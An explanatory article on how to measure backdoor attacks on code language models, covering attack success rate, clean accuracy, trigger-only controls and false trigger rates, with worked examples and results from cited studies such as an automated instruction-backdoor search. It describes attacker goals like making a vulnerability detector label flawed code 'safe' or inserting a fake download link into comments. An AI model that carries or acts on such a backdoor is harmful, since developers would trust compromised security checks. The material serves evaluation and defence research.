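# Measuring attack success and clean-task utility in backdoored code models

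## What a backdoored code model is and what is measured

A code model is a language model that reads or writes program code. Developers use code models to look for security flaws, write comments that explain what a function does, and produce code from a description. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, put into a model or its instructions, that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. The target output is what the attacker wants the model to produce when the trigger is present, and a clean input is one without the trigger.

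A model that checks code for vulnerabilities might take a function as input and output either the type of flaw it found or the word "safe". A backdoored version works as well as any other checker on almost all functions. But when a function contains the trigger, a harmless-looking detail of the code, the model outputs "safe" no matter what flaws the function has. "Safe" is the target output here, and an attacker who can add the trigger to dangerous code can get that code past the check.

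Backdoors were studied in image classifiers before today's code models existed. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. They considered a user who pays someone else to train a model, tests it on private data, and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. An attacker who trains the model therefore wants to reach the accuracy the user expects and also change the model's output on triggered inputs. The first goal is measured by clean-task utility, which is how well the model does its ordinary job on clean inputs. The second is measured by the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output.

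### How a backdoor gets in

Most backdoor attacks studied on code models insert the backdoor during training. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two methods. In data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training data, for example by uploading altered files to GitHub and waiting for someone to train on them. In model poisoning, the attacker runs the training and hands over the finished model. Of the 16 backdoor papers in the survey, 13 use data poisoning and 4 use model poisoning (one uses both). Both methods place the backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

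A backdoor can also be added without changing the model's weights. OpenAI, Google and others let people customise a model by writing system instructions, which the model receives before the user's input and which users normally cannot see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, showed that whoever writes these instructions can include a backdoor in them. They tested six language models on text classification rather than code tasks. On a set of 400 text messages to be classified as spam or legitimate, their simplest attack had an ASR of 1.000 on all six models.

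An instruction backdoor can raise or lower some models' clean accuracy considerably, though Zhang and colleagues describe clean accuracy in that test as comparable to what a benign instruction gives. Claude-3's accuracy on the clean messages fell from 0.943 to 0.835 when the target output was "spam", which is about 43 more messages wrong. On a different dataset, where the task was to label sentences as positive or negative, LLaMA2's clean accuracy rose from 0.785 to 0.855 with the backdoor.

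The benign counterpart of a backdoored model also depends on how the backdoor was inserted. For a training-time backdoor, it is a second model trained without the poisoned examples. For an instruction backdoor, it is the same model given different instructions. If one set of instructions explains the ordinary task better, that will also affect the clean score, whether or not the instructions contain a backdoor.

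### What an attacker would want from each task

A vulnerability detection model takes a piece of code and outputs either a flaw type or "safe". The attacker wants it to output "safe" for vulnerable code. This target output is easy to recognise, but a benign model also gives it often, sometimes wrongly.

In comment generation, the model takes a function and describes what it does in a few sentences. The attacker wants the comment to include a specific link, such as one to a fake download page, in text that otherwise reads normally. A benign model would rarely produce that exact link by accident. Clean-task utility is harder to measure than attack success because a function can have many good comments.

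A code-generation model takes a task description or the first lines of a function and outputs a program. The attacker wants a program that does what the developer asked but contains a chosen security flaw. Models without backdoors also write insecure code fairly often. *SALLM* (Siddiq, da Silva Santos and colleagues, 2023) tested five such models on security-sensitive Python tasks and checked their programs with an automatic code analyser. The estimated chance that at least one program in a batch of one, three or five had a detectable vulnerability ranged from 16% to 59%, depending on the model and settings. An insecure program is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless we know how often the model would write such code without one.

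### The four test conditions

A tester can run a benign model or a backdoored one, on clean inputs or on triggered ones. That makes four conditions.

| | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign model** | Benign baseline: how well the ordinary job goes without a backdoor | Trigger-only control: how often the target output appears without a backdoor |
| **Backdoored model** | Clean-task utility, and the false trigger rate: how often the target output appears without a trigger | Attack success rate |

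The backdoored model's results in the bottom row mean little without the benign model's results in the top row. An accuracy of 0.6 is good if the benign model also gets 0.6, but bad if it gets 0.9. An ASR of 0.5 is unimpressive if the benign model also gives the target output on half of the triggered inputs. Zhang and colleagues estimated the trigger-only control instead of measuring it, taking 0.500 as the rate to beat because there were two possible labels. That estimate is reasonable when the test set has equal numbers of each label and the model favors neither, but running the benign model would have given the actual rate.

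An input can be triggered without having been altered. In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the trigger is the topic of the sentence rather than inserted text, so some original inputs are already triggered. A tester then has to sort inputs into clean and triggered by whether they have that topic.

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean-task utility are each misleading when reported alone. A vulnerability detector that labels all code "safe" has a perfect ASR but is useless, which its false trigger rate of 100% would reveal. An unattacked model matches the benign baseline exactly but has no backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe a less artificial case, an earlier attack on a model that many users train together. By poisoning 10% of the training data, an attacker could make the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Because this happened without any trigger, an ordinary check on held-out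 data would probably have exposed the attack.

Recent papers routinely measure both attack success rate (ASR) and performance on clean inputs. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) calls a poisoning attack "meaningful only if it raises ASR without degrading clean behavior". *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports the ASR and the main performance score on four coding tasks, at several poisoning rates (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered), with a clean model for comparison. Defences also need to be judged on both measures, because a defence could lower the ASR by making the model refuse every request, including clean ones. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a defence for models that write the hardware description language Verilog, therefore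 has to lower the ASR while ensuring that the code the model writes on clean inputs still works.

### The two-part definition in code models

Measuring both attack success and clean-task performance in code models goes back to *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020). Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi believed it was the first study of backdoors in deep learning models of source code. They call a backdoor attack successful if performance on clean test data is unaffected and the model gives the target output with high probability on test data with triggers.

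The task was to predict a function's name from its body. One model design read code as a sequence of tokens, and another read paths through its syntax tree. The trigger was dead code, which never runs or changes what the program does. Some backdoors had a fixed target, the same name every time. For others, the target depended on the input and was the correct name with an extra word in front. The measure of clean-task utility was the F1 score, which balances wrong words in the predicted name against missed ones. The table gives some of the results for dead code that varied from example to example.

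| Model and language | Target output | Poisoning rate | Clean F1, benign | Clean F1, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sequence, Java | Same name every time | 1% | 36.4 | 36.8 | 97.2% |
| Token sequence, Python | Same name every time | 1% | 26.7 | 26.4 | 96.9% |
| Syntax tree, Java | Same name every time | 1% | 42.0 | 40.9 | 94.6% |
| Token sequence, Java | Correct name plus a word | 10% | 36.4 | 38.0 | 67.9% |
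| Token sequence, Python | Correct name plus a word | 10% | 26.7 | 29.1 | 17.3% |

With a fixed target, poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to produce an ASR above 90%, and the clean score barely changed. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi count a drop in the clean score from 42.0 to 40.9 as "unaffected", which may be reasonable, but the definition sets no numerical threshold for "unaffected" or "high probability", so readers have to choose their own.

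The attack in the last row has the largest gain in clean F1 over the benign model, but its backdoor hardly works. Someone who looked only at the F1 column would rank it as the best of the five attacks. Nothing in the attack aimed at a better F1, but the poisoning method may explain the gain. The attack added poisoned copies to the training set and kept the originals, so at a poisoning rate of 10% the backdoored model trained on about 11% more examples than the benign one. In this version of the attack, the extra examples also carried the correct name with one word in front, so they could easily have served as additional training on the ordinary task.

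These results cover three of the four conditions. The trigger-only control is missing, but that probably matters little here because a benign model would almost never produce an arbitrary name by itself. The missing control would matter much more for a target like "safe".

### The ARIA study

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction backdoors in current commercial models under all four conditions and on all three tasks described above. Its attack, ARIA, is an automated search. GPT-4o writes a candidate instruction, the target model is run with it on clean and triggered samples, and the results go back to GPT-4o for the next attempt, for up to 20 rounds. A candidate is accepted only if it has an ASR of at least 80% on the samples used in the search and a clean score no lower than that of a benign instruction. It must also get past an automatic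 audit, which is separate from the two measurements here.

Chen and colleagues tested Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3 Flash and Claude-Sonnet 4.6 through their makers' hosted services between December 2025 and March 2026, without access to the weights. For each task they ran a benign instruction on clean and on triggered inputs, then ARIA, then three earlier attacks. These were the word-based attack of Zhang and colleagues, and BadChain and DarkMind, which target step-by-step reasoning. In the trigger-only control, the target output appeared on at most 7.5% of triggered inputs, so the study's high success rates come from the instructions and not from the trigger alone.

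The comparison between attacks is less even. None of the three earlier attacks was designed for code, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt them. They gave all three the same fixed trigger, whereas ARIA used a search to fit each instruction to the task and the model.

Removing parts of ARIA's search to see what each contributes shows why one metric is not enough. On vulnerability detection with Mistral-Large, the full version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.818 and a clean accuracy of 0.482. Without feedback from clean samples, the ASR rose to 0.889 and accuracy fell to 0.312. Without feedback from triggered samples, accuracy stayed at 0.482 but the ASR fell to 0.037. Someone looking only at ASR would therefore prefer the first reduced version to the full one, and someone looking only at accuracy would rate the second equal to the full one, even though its backdoor almost never works.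 These results come from one model and at most 47 test items, so the rise from 0.818 to 0.889 may be noise, but the fall to 0.037 is very unlikely to be.

Chen and colleagues took test items for all three tasks from SALLM, a benchmark that Siddiq and colleagues built to measure the security of code written by language models. It has 100 Python items covering 45 types of vulnerability. Siddiq and colleagues based the items on Stack Overflow questions, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and the documentation of two code analysis tools, and wrote some of the underlying examples themselves. Each item includes a working but insecure solution, a test of whether new code works, and a test of whether it is secure. This suits code generation well, but SALLM was not designed to score vulnerability detectors or comment writers. Chen and colleagues reused 47 of its items for vulnerability detection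 and 72 for comment writing. For code generation, they used the items on two common flaws, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, and collected another 5,420 code samples from GitHub.

On clean inputs, ARIA's backdoored instructions scored higher on average than the benign instruction in vulnerability detection, comment generation and one of the two code generation tests. An attack does not have to improve clean-input scores to meet the two-part definition.

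## How the attack success rate is calculated

To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), a tester has to decide which test items to use, how to add the trigger to them, and which outputs count as the target output. Write D for the set of test items, t(x) for item x with the trigger added, M for the model, and S for the success test, the rule that decides whether an output counts. S is 1 for an output that counts and 0 for one that does not. Then

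ASR(M) = (sum of S(M(t(x))) over all x in D) ÷ (number of items in D)

Researchers fill in D, t and S differently, and the same model can get quite different rates depending on how they do it.

### Which inputs to count

If D is the whole test set, the ASR in classification includes correct answers that the model would have given without the attack. Suppose a test set has 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, and a benign classifier gets 90% of each group right. It labels 45 of the positive reviews and 5 of the negative ones "positive". If "positive" is the target output, a trigger that has no effect has an ASR of 50%.

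Many studies of classifiers therefore count only items whose true label is not the target. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), which presents an attack on text classifiers, defines ASR as the percentage of test items with a non-target label that the model assigns to the target label when the trigger is present. This rule excludes the 50 positive reviews, so the useless trigger scores 10% (5 out of 50), which is just the classifier's ordinary error rate. The rule removes the target outputs that were correct, but it still counts the ones a benign model would have given by mistake.

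For a vulnerability detector whose target output is "safe", the rule limits the test to functions that have a flaw. The rule makes little difference in comment generation, because no function's correct description includes the attacker's link.

*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a variant called the label flip rate, which covers samples that "were not originally the target class" but are classified that way because of the attack. "Originally" could refer to the true label or to the model's output before the trigger was added. If the target class is "safe" and a detector already labels a flawed function "safe" without the trigger, the function counts under the first reading but not the second.

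ASR also depends on the kind of items in D. In Chen and colleagues' ARIA study, the average ASR for vulnerability detection was 0.927 on Python code. On tasks in four other languages, individual results ranged from 0.048 (Claude-Sonnet on C++) to 0.842 (GPT-5.4 on Go).

### Adding the trigger and judging the output

The simplest trigger is a fixed piece of text added to every item. BITE instead uses a list of ordinary words. For each test sentence, a program goes through the list and adds a word only where a language model rates it as plausible. The number of words added varies, but each sentence counts as one triggered input. ASR therefore depends on both how well the program adds words and how strongly the backdoored model responds to them.

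Some triggers do not fit every item. For example, a trigger that renames a local variable only works in functions that have one. Testers can drop the other functions, which limits the ASR to those that remain, or count them as failures, which lowers the ASR. Either is defensible, but readers need to know which the testers chose. Other triggers are already in the test items, as in ARIA's comment generation test, where all 72 functions had the feature that served as the trigger.

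Adding the trigger must not change the correct answer. If it turns a negative review into a positive one, "positive" is the correct label. Gupta and colleagues try to prevent this by using a similarity score to discard word changes that move a sentence too far from its original meaning. With code, a tester can often check more directly by running the same tests on a function before and after adding the trigger.

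The success test is easy to write when the target is a label. In the ARIA study, Chen and colleagues looked for the answer "safe" in vulnerability detection, the attacker's link in comments, and text patterns of the chosen flaw in generated programs. The choice of test matters much more for generated programs. A strict text match will miss a target output that the model has slightly altered, and a loose one can count harmless text as a success.

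A model can also give different outputs to the same input, so the tester must decide whether to score one output per input, average over several, or count the input as a success if any output hits the target. The last method gives the highest rate, so its results are not comparable with a rate from single outputs. The main ARIA results come from models at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the output. Across six temperatures from 0 to 1, the ASR for vulnerability detection on GPT-5.4 stayed between 0.889 and 1.000.

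### A worked example

Suppose a tester adds the trigger to 100 functions and runs two vulnerability detectors on them, one benign and one backdoored. The benign detector labels 40 of the functions "safe", which is the target output. The backdoored detector labels the same 40 and another 50 "safe".

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | How often the attacker gets "safe" when the trigger is present, for whatever reason |
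| ASR on the items where the benign model does not say "safe" | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% | How often the backdoor changes the outcome when there is an outcome to change |
| Rise over the benign model | 90% − 40% = 50 points | How much the backdoor adds across all the triggered inputs |

All three figures are correct. Someone who wants to know how much triggered code will get past the detector needs the 90%. Someone comparing two ways of inserting a backdoor probably wants the 83%, because test items that the detector would have missed anyway don't lower an attack's score. The 50 points show how much worse off the detector's users are than they would be with a benign model and the same triggered code.

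Calculating the 83% requires results for each item, not just the two totals. If the backdoored model labeled "safe" only 35 of the 40 items that the benign model labeled "safe", and 55 of the other 60, the raw ASR would still be 90% and the rise still 50 points, but the rate on those 60 items would be 92%.

Gupta and colleagues' rule gives another figure. Suppose 30 of the 100 functions really are safe and the benign model recognises all of them, so its other 10 "safe" answers are mistakes. Leaving out the 30 safe functions makes the ASR 60 out of 70, or 86%, and the benign model's rate 10 out of 70, or 14%. The rise is now 71 points instead of 50, from the same outputs. A paper that reports a rise therefore has to use the same D for both models and state what D contains.

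### The trigger-only control

In this example, the benign model's 40% is the trigger-only control. The model's target outputs come from ordinary mistakes, correct answers that happen to match the target, or some effect of the trigger itself.

In the ARIA study, the control rate was at most 0.075, so the choice among the three figures makes little difference there. The study's use of a single control rate for each model and task is a weakness, because ARIA's triggers differ from the fixed trigger that the three earlier attacks shared, and a different trigger could have a different control rate.

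The control can be far larger. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested attacks on text classifiers whose trigger is a way of writing rather than a particular word. One attack rewrites each sentence in a chosen style, such as that of the Bible or of poetry, and another rewrites it with an unusual sentence structure. Shen and colleagues trained one model on clean data and one on poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test set. They call the gap between the two rates the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

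ASRD = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the benign model |

Some of their results for BERT, a widely used text model, are below. For comparison, the results include an attack that simply inserts fixed words. All figures are percentages except the ASRD, which is in points.

| Trigger | Test data | ASR, benign model | ASR, poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Film reviews | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
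| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive posts | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| Biblical style | News topics | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |

All six attacks have a high raw ASR, but the style attacks have a low ASRD, and Shen and colleagues conclude that researchers had greatly overestimated the style attacks. They count an attack as significantly overestimated when the benign model's ASR is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. Even the sentence structure attack on film reviews barely exceeds that threshold.

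Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the high benign rates. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which any model may misclassify, and it can change the meaning so that the target label becomes correct. Both seem likely to play a part, but a test for unusual text flagged only 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry, while benign models assigned roughly 80% of them to the target label. Shen and colleagues also define the ASR over all poisoned test samples and do not mention removing those whose true label was already the target. Any such samples in the test set would also have raised the benign rate.

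The ASRD has its own drawback, because a high benign rate leaves little room for an increase. The benign rate on the film reviews was 79.98%, so no attack on them could have an ASRD above 20.02 points. The biblical style attack reached 14.72. If the poisoned model kept all of the benign model's target outputs, the backdoor worked on about 74% of the remaining reviews. The same calculation for hate speech gives only about 11%. The ASRD is low for both attacks, even though the backdoor is fairly effective on the film reviews and barely works on hate speech.

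The absolute value in the formula is also a mistake, or at least unhelpful, because a poisoned model that gives the target output less often than the benign one would get a positive ASRD, as if the attack had worked. Keeping the sign would be better.

### Natural backdoors and controls assumed to be zero

Shen and colleagues' style triggers rewrite whole sentences, so it is not very surprising that benign models react to them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that benign models can also react to small changes in code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, whose first two authors also led the ARIA study, they took code models trained normally on clean data and searched for variable or function names that would push the output towards a chosen target. They call a model's response to such a name a natural backdoor, since no attacker put it there.

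The effect was largest in defect detection. The test functions came from two open-source C projects, and one target was to make a model call defective code non-defective.

| Benign model | Clean accuracy | ASR of the natural trigger, "defective" to "non-defective" |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.3% | 57.18% |
| CodeT5 | 60.4% | 9.94% |
| UniXcoder | 65.6% | 73.82% |

The three models have similar clean accuracy but respond very differently to their natural triggers, so clean accuracy does not predict how large a control will be. The denominator is also unclear. Chen and colleagues describe this ASR as a share of the samples that the model did not already assign to the target, but their printed formula divides by all the samples. In the example with 100 functions, if the same 40 had been "safe" before the trigger too, the description would give 83% and the formula 50%. If they calculated the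 rates as printed, the table understates how well the natural triggers worked on the functions that could flip.

Natural triggers were much weaker when the model had to write something. In code summarisation, the aim was to replace a key word in the summary with its opposite, such as "open" with "close", and the ASR ranged from about 1% to 22% across five models. One trigger the researchers found on a small copy of GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-3.5 itself 12% of the time, but two others did not work there.

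These rates come from names that an optimised search selected because they worked, so a trigger picked without looking at the model would probably have a much smaller effect. But many attacks involve a search. BITE selects the words that it can tie most closely to the target label in the training data, which may favour words already associated with that label. ARIA adjusts the trigger in response to the target model's outputs. Its low control rates suggest that a search need not end up on a natural trigger, but the control was needed to find that out.

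It is therefore reasonable to assume a control rate of zero for a target like the attacker's link, but not for one like "safe". Where possible, the benign control model should also have the same training data as the backdoored one. Chen and colleagues traced natural triggers partly to words that occur unusually often alongside the target in the training data, and triggers they found on one model generally worked less well on a model trained on other data.

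### The false trigger rate

Even when the ASR is high and the control is near zero, a tester also needs the false trigger rate, which measures how often the backdoored model produces the attacker's target output on clean inputs. The formula is the same as for the ASR, with x in place of t(x). As with the ASR, D should exclude inputs whose correct output is already the target, so that a detector correctly calling a safe function "safe" does not count as a false trigger.

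The ARIA study uses "false positive rate" for the rate at which the target output appears on clean inputs. This rate was zero in most settings and highest, at 0.259, for vulnerability detection on Mistral-Large, where the ASR was 0.818. Chen and colleagues describe the target output as rare on clean inputs, but in this setting the detector wrongly labeled about a quarter of them "safe". The gap between triggered and clean inputs was about 56 percentage points, much smaller than the ASR alone would suggest.

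Comment generation needed a different set of clean inputs because every function in the attack test already had the trigger. Chen and colleagues used 28 other items from the same benchmark that lacked it. This was sensible, but the two rates come from different functions, which could explain some of the gap between them.

Most measurements of the false trigger rate use ordinary inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of backdoored models that use software tools, with 5,000 general-purpose queries for each setup. With a one-word trigger, the three models gave the target output on 0.8% to 1.2% of these queries. With a two-word trigger, the rate was 0.2% to 0.3%. The ASR stayed above 94% throughout. The test is worth doing because even a 1% rate would mean regular accidental activations in a tool that people use all day. But ordinary queries seldom resemble the trigger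 closely, so a model could pass this test and still respond to any query that contained one of the two trigger words.

Testers can use near-miss inputs to check whether a backdoor activates only on its exact trigger. A near miss resembles the trigger without being it, such as part of the trigger, a paraphrase of it, or a different change of the same kind. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier attack, SOS, that was meant to activate only when all of several trigger words were present. Its designers trained the model on correctly labeled sentences with one of the words missing, so that it would learn to ignore incomplete triggers. A tester can build near misses in the same way.

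Experiments from July 2026 show that testing code models only on ordinary inputs can miss a lot. The researchers trained dozens of poisoned variants of CodeGen-350M, a small generator of Python code. Some variants used comments as triggers, and others used changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable or a line of dead code. A benign version of the model never produced the attacker's code when given any of these triggers, so the trigger-only control rate was zero.

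With comment triggers and a poisoning rate of 5%, the average ASR was 90.7% and the false trigger rate on ordinary inputs was 2.0%. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the ASR was practically the same, at 90.8%, but the false trigger rate was 16.5%, so the ASR alone is not enough to choose between the two poisoning rates.

A model trained on three trigger comments, each with its own target output, produced the correct target for the comment 89.3% of the time and one of the other targets 0.33% of the time on average. But models trained on a single comment also produced the attacker's code on 14.5% to 22% of inputs containing a paraphrase of it, compared with 2.0% of ordinary inputs.

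The models with structural triggers were far less specific. The researchers trained five models, each on a different structural trigger, and then tested each model on the other four triggers. Four of the models produced the attacker's code on 35% to 55% of inputs with the other triggers, compared with 45% to 63% of inputs with their own. These four seem to have learned to respond to unusual-looking code in general. The fifth model hardly responded to any trigger in that test, including its own (5%, against 55.5% in an earlier test), so its low response to the other triggers is not evidence of precision.

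For those four models, calling the ASR the success rate of a particular trigger is a little misleading, since a different trigger would have worked nearly as well. This makes the backdoor harder to hide, because ordinary developers may set it off by accident and a defender can find it without guessing the exact trigger. A tester should run the near misses on a benign model too, as with the triggered inputs, because some unusual code will produce the target output even without a backdoor.

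## Vulnerability detection: accuracy and wrongly "safe" verdicts

Vulnerability detection comes in two forms. In the simpler one, the model reads a function and answers "vulnerable" or "safe". In the other, it names the type of flaw, or answers "safe" if it finds none. The names usually come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) describes the two-answer form as only a first step, because developers also want to know which flaw they have.

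A model that has to name the type of vulnerability can also name the wrong type. If it mistakes an SQL injection flaw for cross-site scripting, the developer still gets a warning and will probably look at the code, whereas a wrong "safe" verdict gives no warning. Accuracy counts both errors equally, but the attacker wants only the wrong "safe" verdict.

### Scoring a detector

The two-answer form has four possible outcomes. A table of how often each one occurs is called a confusion matrix.

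| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable function** | True positive (TP): a caught flaw | False negative (FN): a missed flaw |
| **Safe function** | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN): a correct pass |

The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ all functions
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions caught
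- False alarm rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of safe functions flagged
- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of warnings that are right
- F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean functions, 50 of them vulnerable. The benign detector catches 30 of the 50 and raises 95 false alarms. The backdoored detector answers "safe" more often, so it catches only 15 but raises only 19 false alarms. The last column shows a detector that answers "safe" every time.

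| | Benign | Backdoored | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions caught, of 50 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 950 safe functions | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Recall | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| F1 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 0% |

The backdoored detector misses 15 more flaws than the benign one but raises 76 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy is 6.1 points higher even though its recall is half as high. The useless detector has the highest accuracy of the three. F1 shows that the useless detector is poor, but it is still slightly higher for the backdoored detector than for the benign one.

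Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, reject both accuracy and F1 for this task. Accuracy rewards a bias towards "not vulnerable" when most code is not vulnerable, and F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score. Their main concern about F1 is that a detector with a good score could still give developers too many false alarms. When the target output is "safe", the greater concern is that a good F1 could hide missed vulnerabilities, because a drop in false alarms can offset a rise in misses.

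Which detector is more accurate also depends on the proportion of vulnerable functions in the test. If half of the functions were vulnerable and each detector kept its recall and false alarm rate, the benign detector would score 75% and the backdoored one 64%. The backdoored detector would score higher if fewer than about 21% were vulnerable. Researchers sometimes balance their data, as in *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection*, so the same backdoor could appear to improve accuracy in one paper and reduce it in another.

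### Why a false trigger looks like a missed flaw

When the target output is "safe" and the clean inputs are vulnerable functions, the false trigger rate is the fraction of those functions that the detector wrongly labels safe. In the two-answer form, this equals 1 minus recall, which is 70% for the backdoored detector in the example.

A wrong "safe" verdict could mean that the backdoor activated by accident or that the model overlooked the flaw, and nothing in the output shows which. The attacker's link in a comment, by contrast, does point to a backdoor.

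The benign detector, which gives a rough baseline, misses 40% of the same functions, so the backdoored detector misses 30 percentage points more. These extra misses may not be accidental activations, since poisoned training or a reworded instruction can make a model less likely to report flaws in general. A tester could check whether the extra misses occur mostly in functions that resemble the trigger. If they do, the backdoor is the more likely cause, though the developer loses the same warnings either way.

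### ARIA's detection test

Chen and colleagues asked four models to label each of 47 items with a CWE number or "safe". The items cover 11 types of weakness from a yearly list of the most dangerous. Clean accuracy averaged 0.463 across the models with the benign instruction and 0.576 with ARIA's backdoored instructions. On Mistral-Large, it rose from 0.296 to 0.482, but the backdoored model's rate of "safe" answers on clean inputs was 0.259, compared with at most 0.037 with the benign instruction.

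Almost certainly none of the clean items were safe, which affects how these numbers should be interpreted. Every item in SALLM comes with an insecure solution, and Siddiq and colleagues describe no secure counterpart. Chen and colleagues also mention only the unsafe implementations. Another group chose SALLM for *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) because they needed examples of vulnerable code. Some doubt remains because Chen and colleagues write that they selected "code prompts", which in SALLM are unfinished functions. But an unfinished function has no settled right answer, so the insecure solutions are the more plausible test inputs.

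If every item was vulnerable, the test cannot measure false alarms, because a detector that reported a flaw in every function would not be penalised. The very low rate of "safe" answers under the benign instruction may partly reflect a tendency to report flaws regardless of the code, which would cause frequent false alarms on ordinary code, since most of it is safe.

It also means that ARIA's gain in accuracy has a different source from the gain in the 1,000-function example. There, answering "safe" more often raised accuracy because most functions were safe. Here a "safe" answer is always wrong, so the backdoored instruction can only have raised accuracy by getting the model to name the right type more often. The table splits the clean results on Mistral-Large into three outcomes. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and could include a few unusable answers.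 The third row shows the reduced version of ARIA's search that had no feedback from triggered samples.

| Instruction | Right type | "Safe" | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.296 | at most 0.037 | at least 0.667 |
| ARIA | 0.482 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| ARIA without feedback from triggered samples | 0.482 | 0.000 | 0.518 |

On clean (trigger-free) code, Mistral-Large gave some kind of warning on at least 96% of the flawed items with the benign instruction and on 74% with ARIA's backdoored instruction. Recall, counting any warning as a detection, fell by at least 22 points, while accuracy in naming the exact vulnerability type rose by about 19. The backdoored instruction is therefore more useful to a developer who needs the exact type, but less useful to one who only needs to know that something is wrong.

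The last two rows have the same accuracy, but the model missed about a quarter of the flaws entirely with one instruction and none with the other, whose backdoor barely worked. With the instructions from two other reduced versions of the search, both of which had a higher ASR than the full version, the model answered "safe" on 0.370 of the clean inputs. This tentatively suggests that the wrong "safe" verdicts came with the backdoor and not with the improved task description, but each version is a single search on a single model.

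These rates come from a small number of test items. Most of the detection scores are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that 27 items were left for testing after 20 of the 47 were used during the search. If so, the model named the vulnerability type correctly for 13 items with ARIA's instruction and 8 with the benign one. Chance could explain part of that gap.

How flaw types are scored may also be part of the explanation. CWE numbers form a hierarchy, in which SQL injection, for example, sits under a broader category of flaws in database queries. Siddiq and colleagues gave each item the most specific number that fits. Chen and colleagues mention no partial credit, so a model that named the broader category would presumably get none. An instruction that made clear how specific the answer should be could then raise accuracy without helping the model find more flaws.

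### Results in other programming languages

Chen and colleagues also tested detection on 94 tasks from CWEval, a benchmark for the security of generated code: 31 in C, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++ and 19 in Go. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Model | C | JavaScript | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.290 / 0.742 | 0.522 / 0.609 | 0.286 / 0.762 | 0.421 / 0.790 |
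| GPT-5.4 | 0.548 / 0.548 | 0.652 / 0.783 | 0.667 / 0.619 | 0.684 / 0.842 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 0.516 / 0.387 | 0.565 / 0.435 | 0.667 / 0.381 | 0.579 / 0.526 |
| Claude-Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 / 0.129 | 0.609 / 0.174 | 0.762 / 0.048 | 0.579 / 0.211 |

The average ASR in each language was between 0.45 and 0.59, well below the 0.927 on Python. Chen and colleagues conclude that ARIA generalises well across languages. That conclusion seems fair for GPT-5.4 but generous for Claude-Sonnet, which gave the target output on only one of 21 C++ items.

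These results have no benign baseline, so they don't show whether the backdoored instructions preserved accuracy in the new languages. They also omit the rate of "safe" answers on clean inputs, which matters most for Mistral-Large. It got only 29% of the clean C++ items right, and if it labeled many of the others "safe", part of its 0.762 ASR is not due to the trigger.

Chen and colleagues do not state whether any of these items were safe code. Claude-Sonnet's C++ result suggests that few of the C++ items were. If many had been safe, a model that classified 76% of the clean items correctly would presumably have labelled several of them safe, unless the trigger made it more likely to label code vulnerable.

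### Triggers that keep the code's meaning

ARIA's backdoors are in the instructions, while the backdoor in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (December 2025) comes from poisoned training data. The trigger is a change of coding style that replaces a common way of writing something with a rarer one, without changing what the program does.

For defect detection, the researchers used Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C functions labeled as defective or non-defective. They trained three models: CodeBERT (125 million parameters), CodeT5 (220 million) and StarCoder (3 billion). All figures in the table are percentages.

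| Model | Poisoning rate | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1 | 63.61 | 63.31 | 70.46 |
| CodeBERT | 5 | 63.61 | 63.14 | 93.17 |
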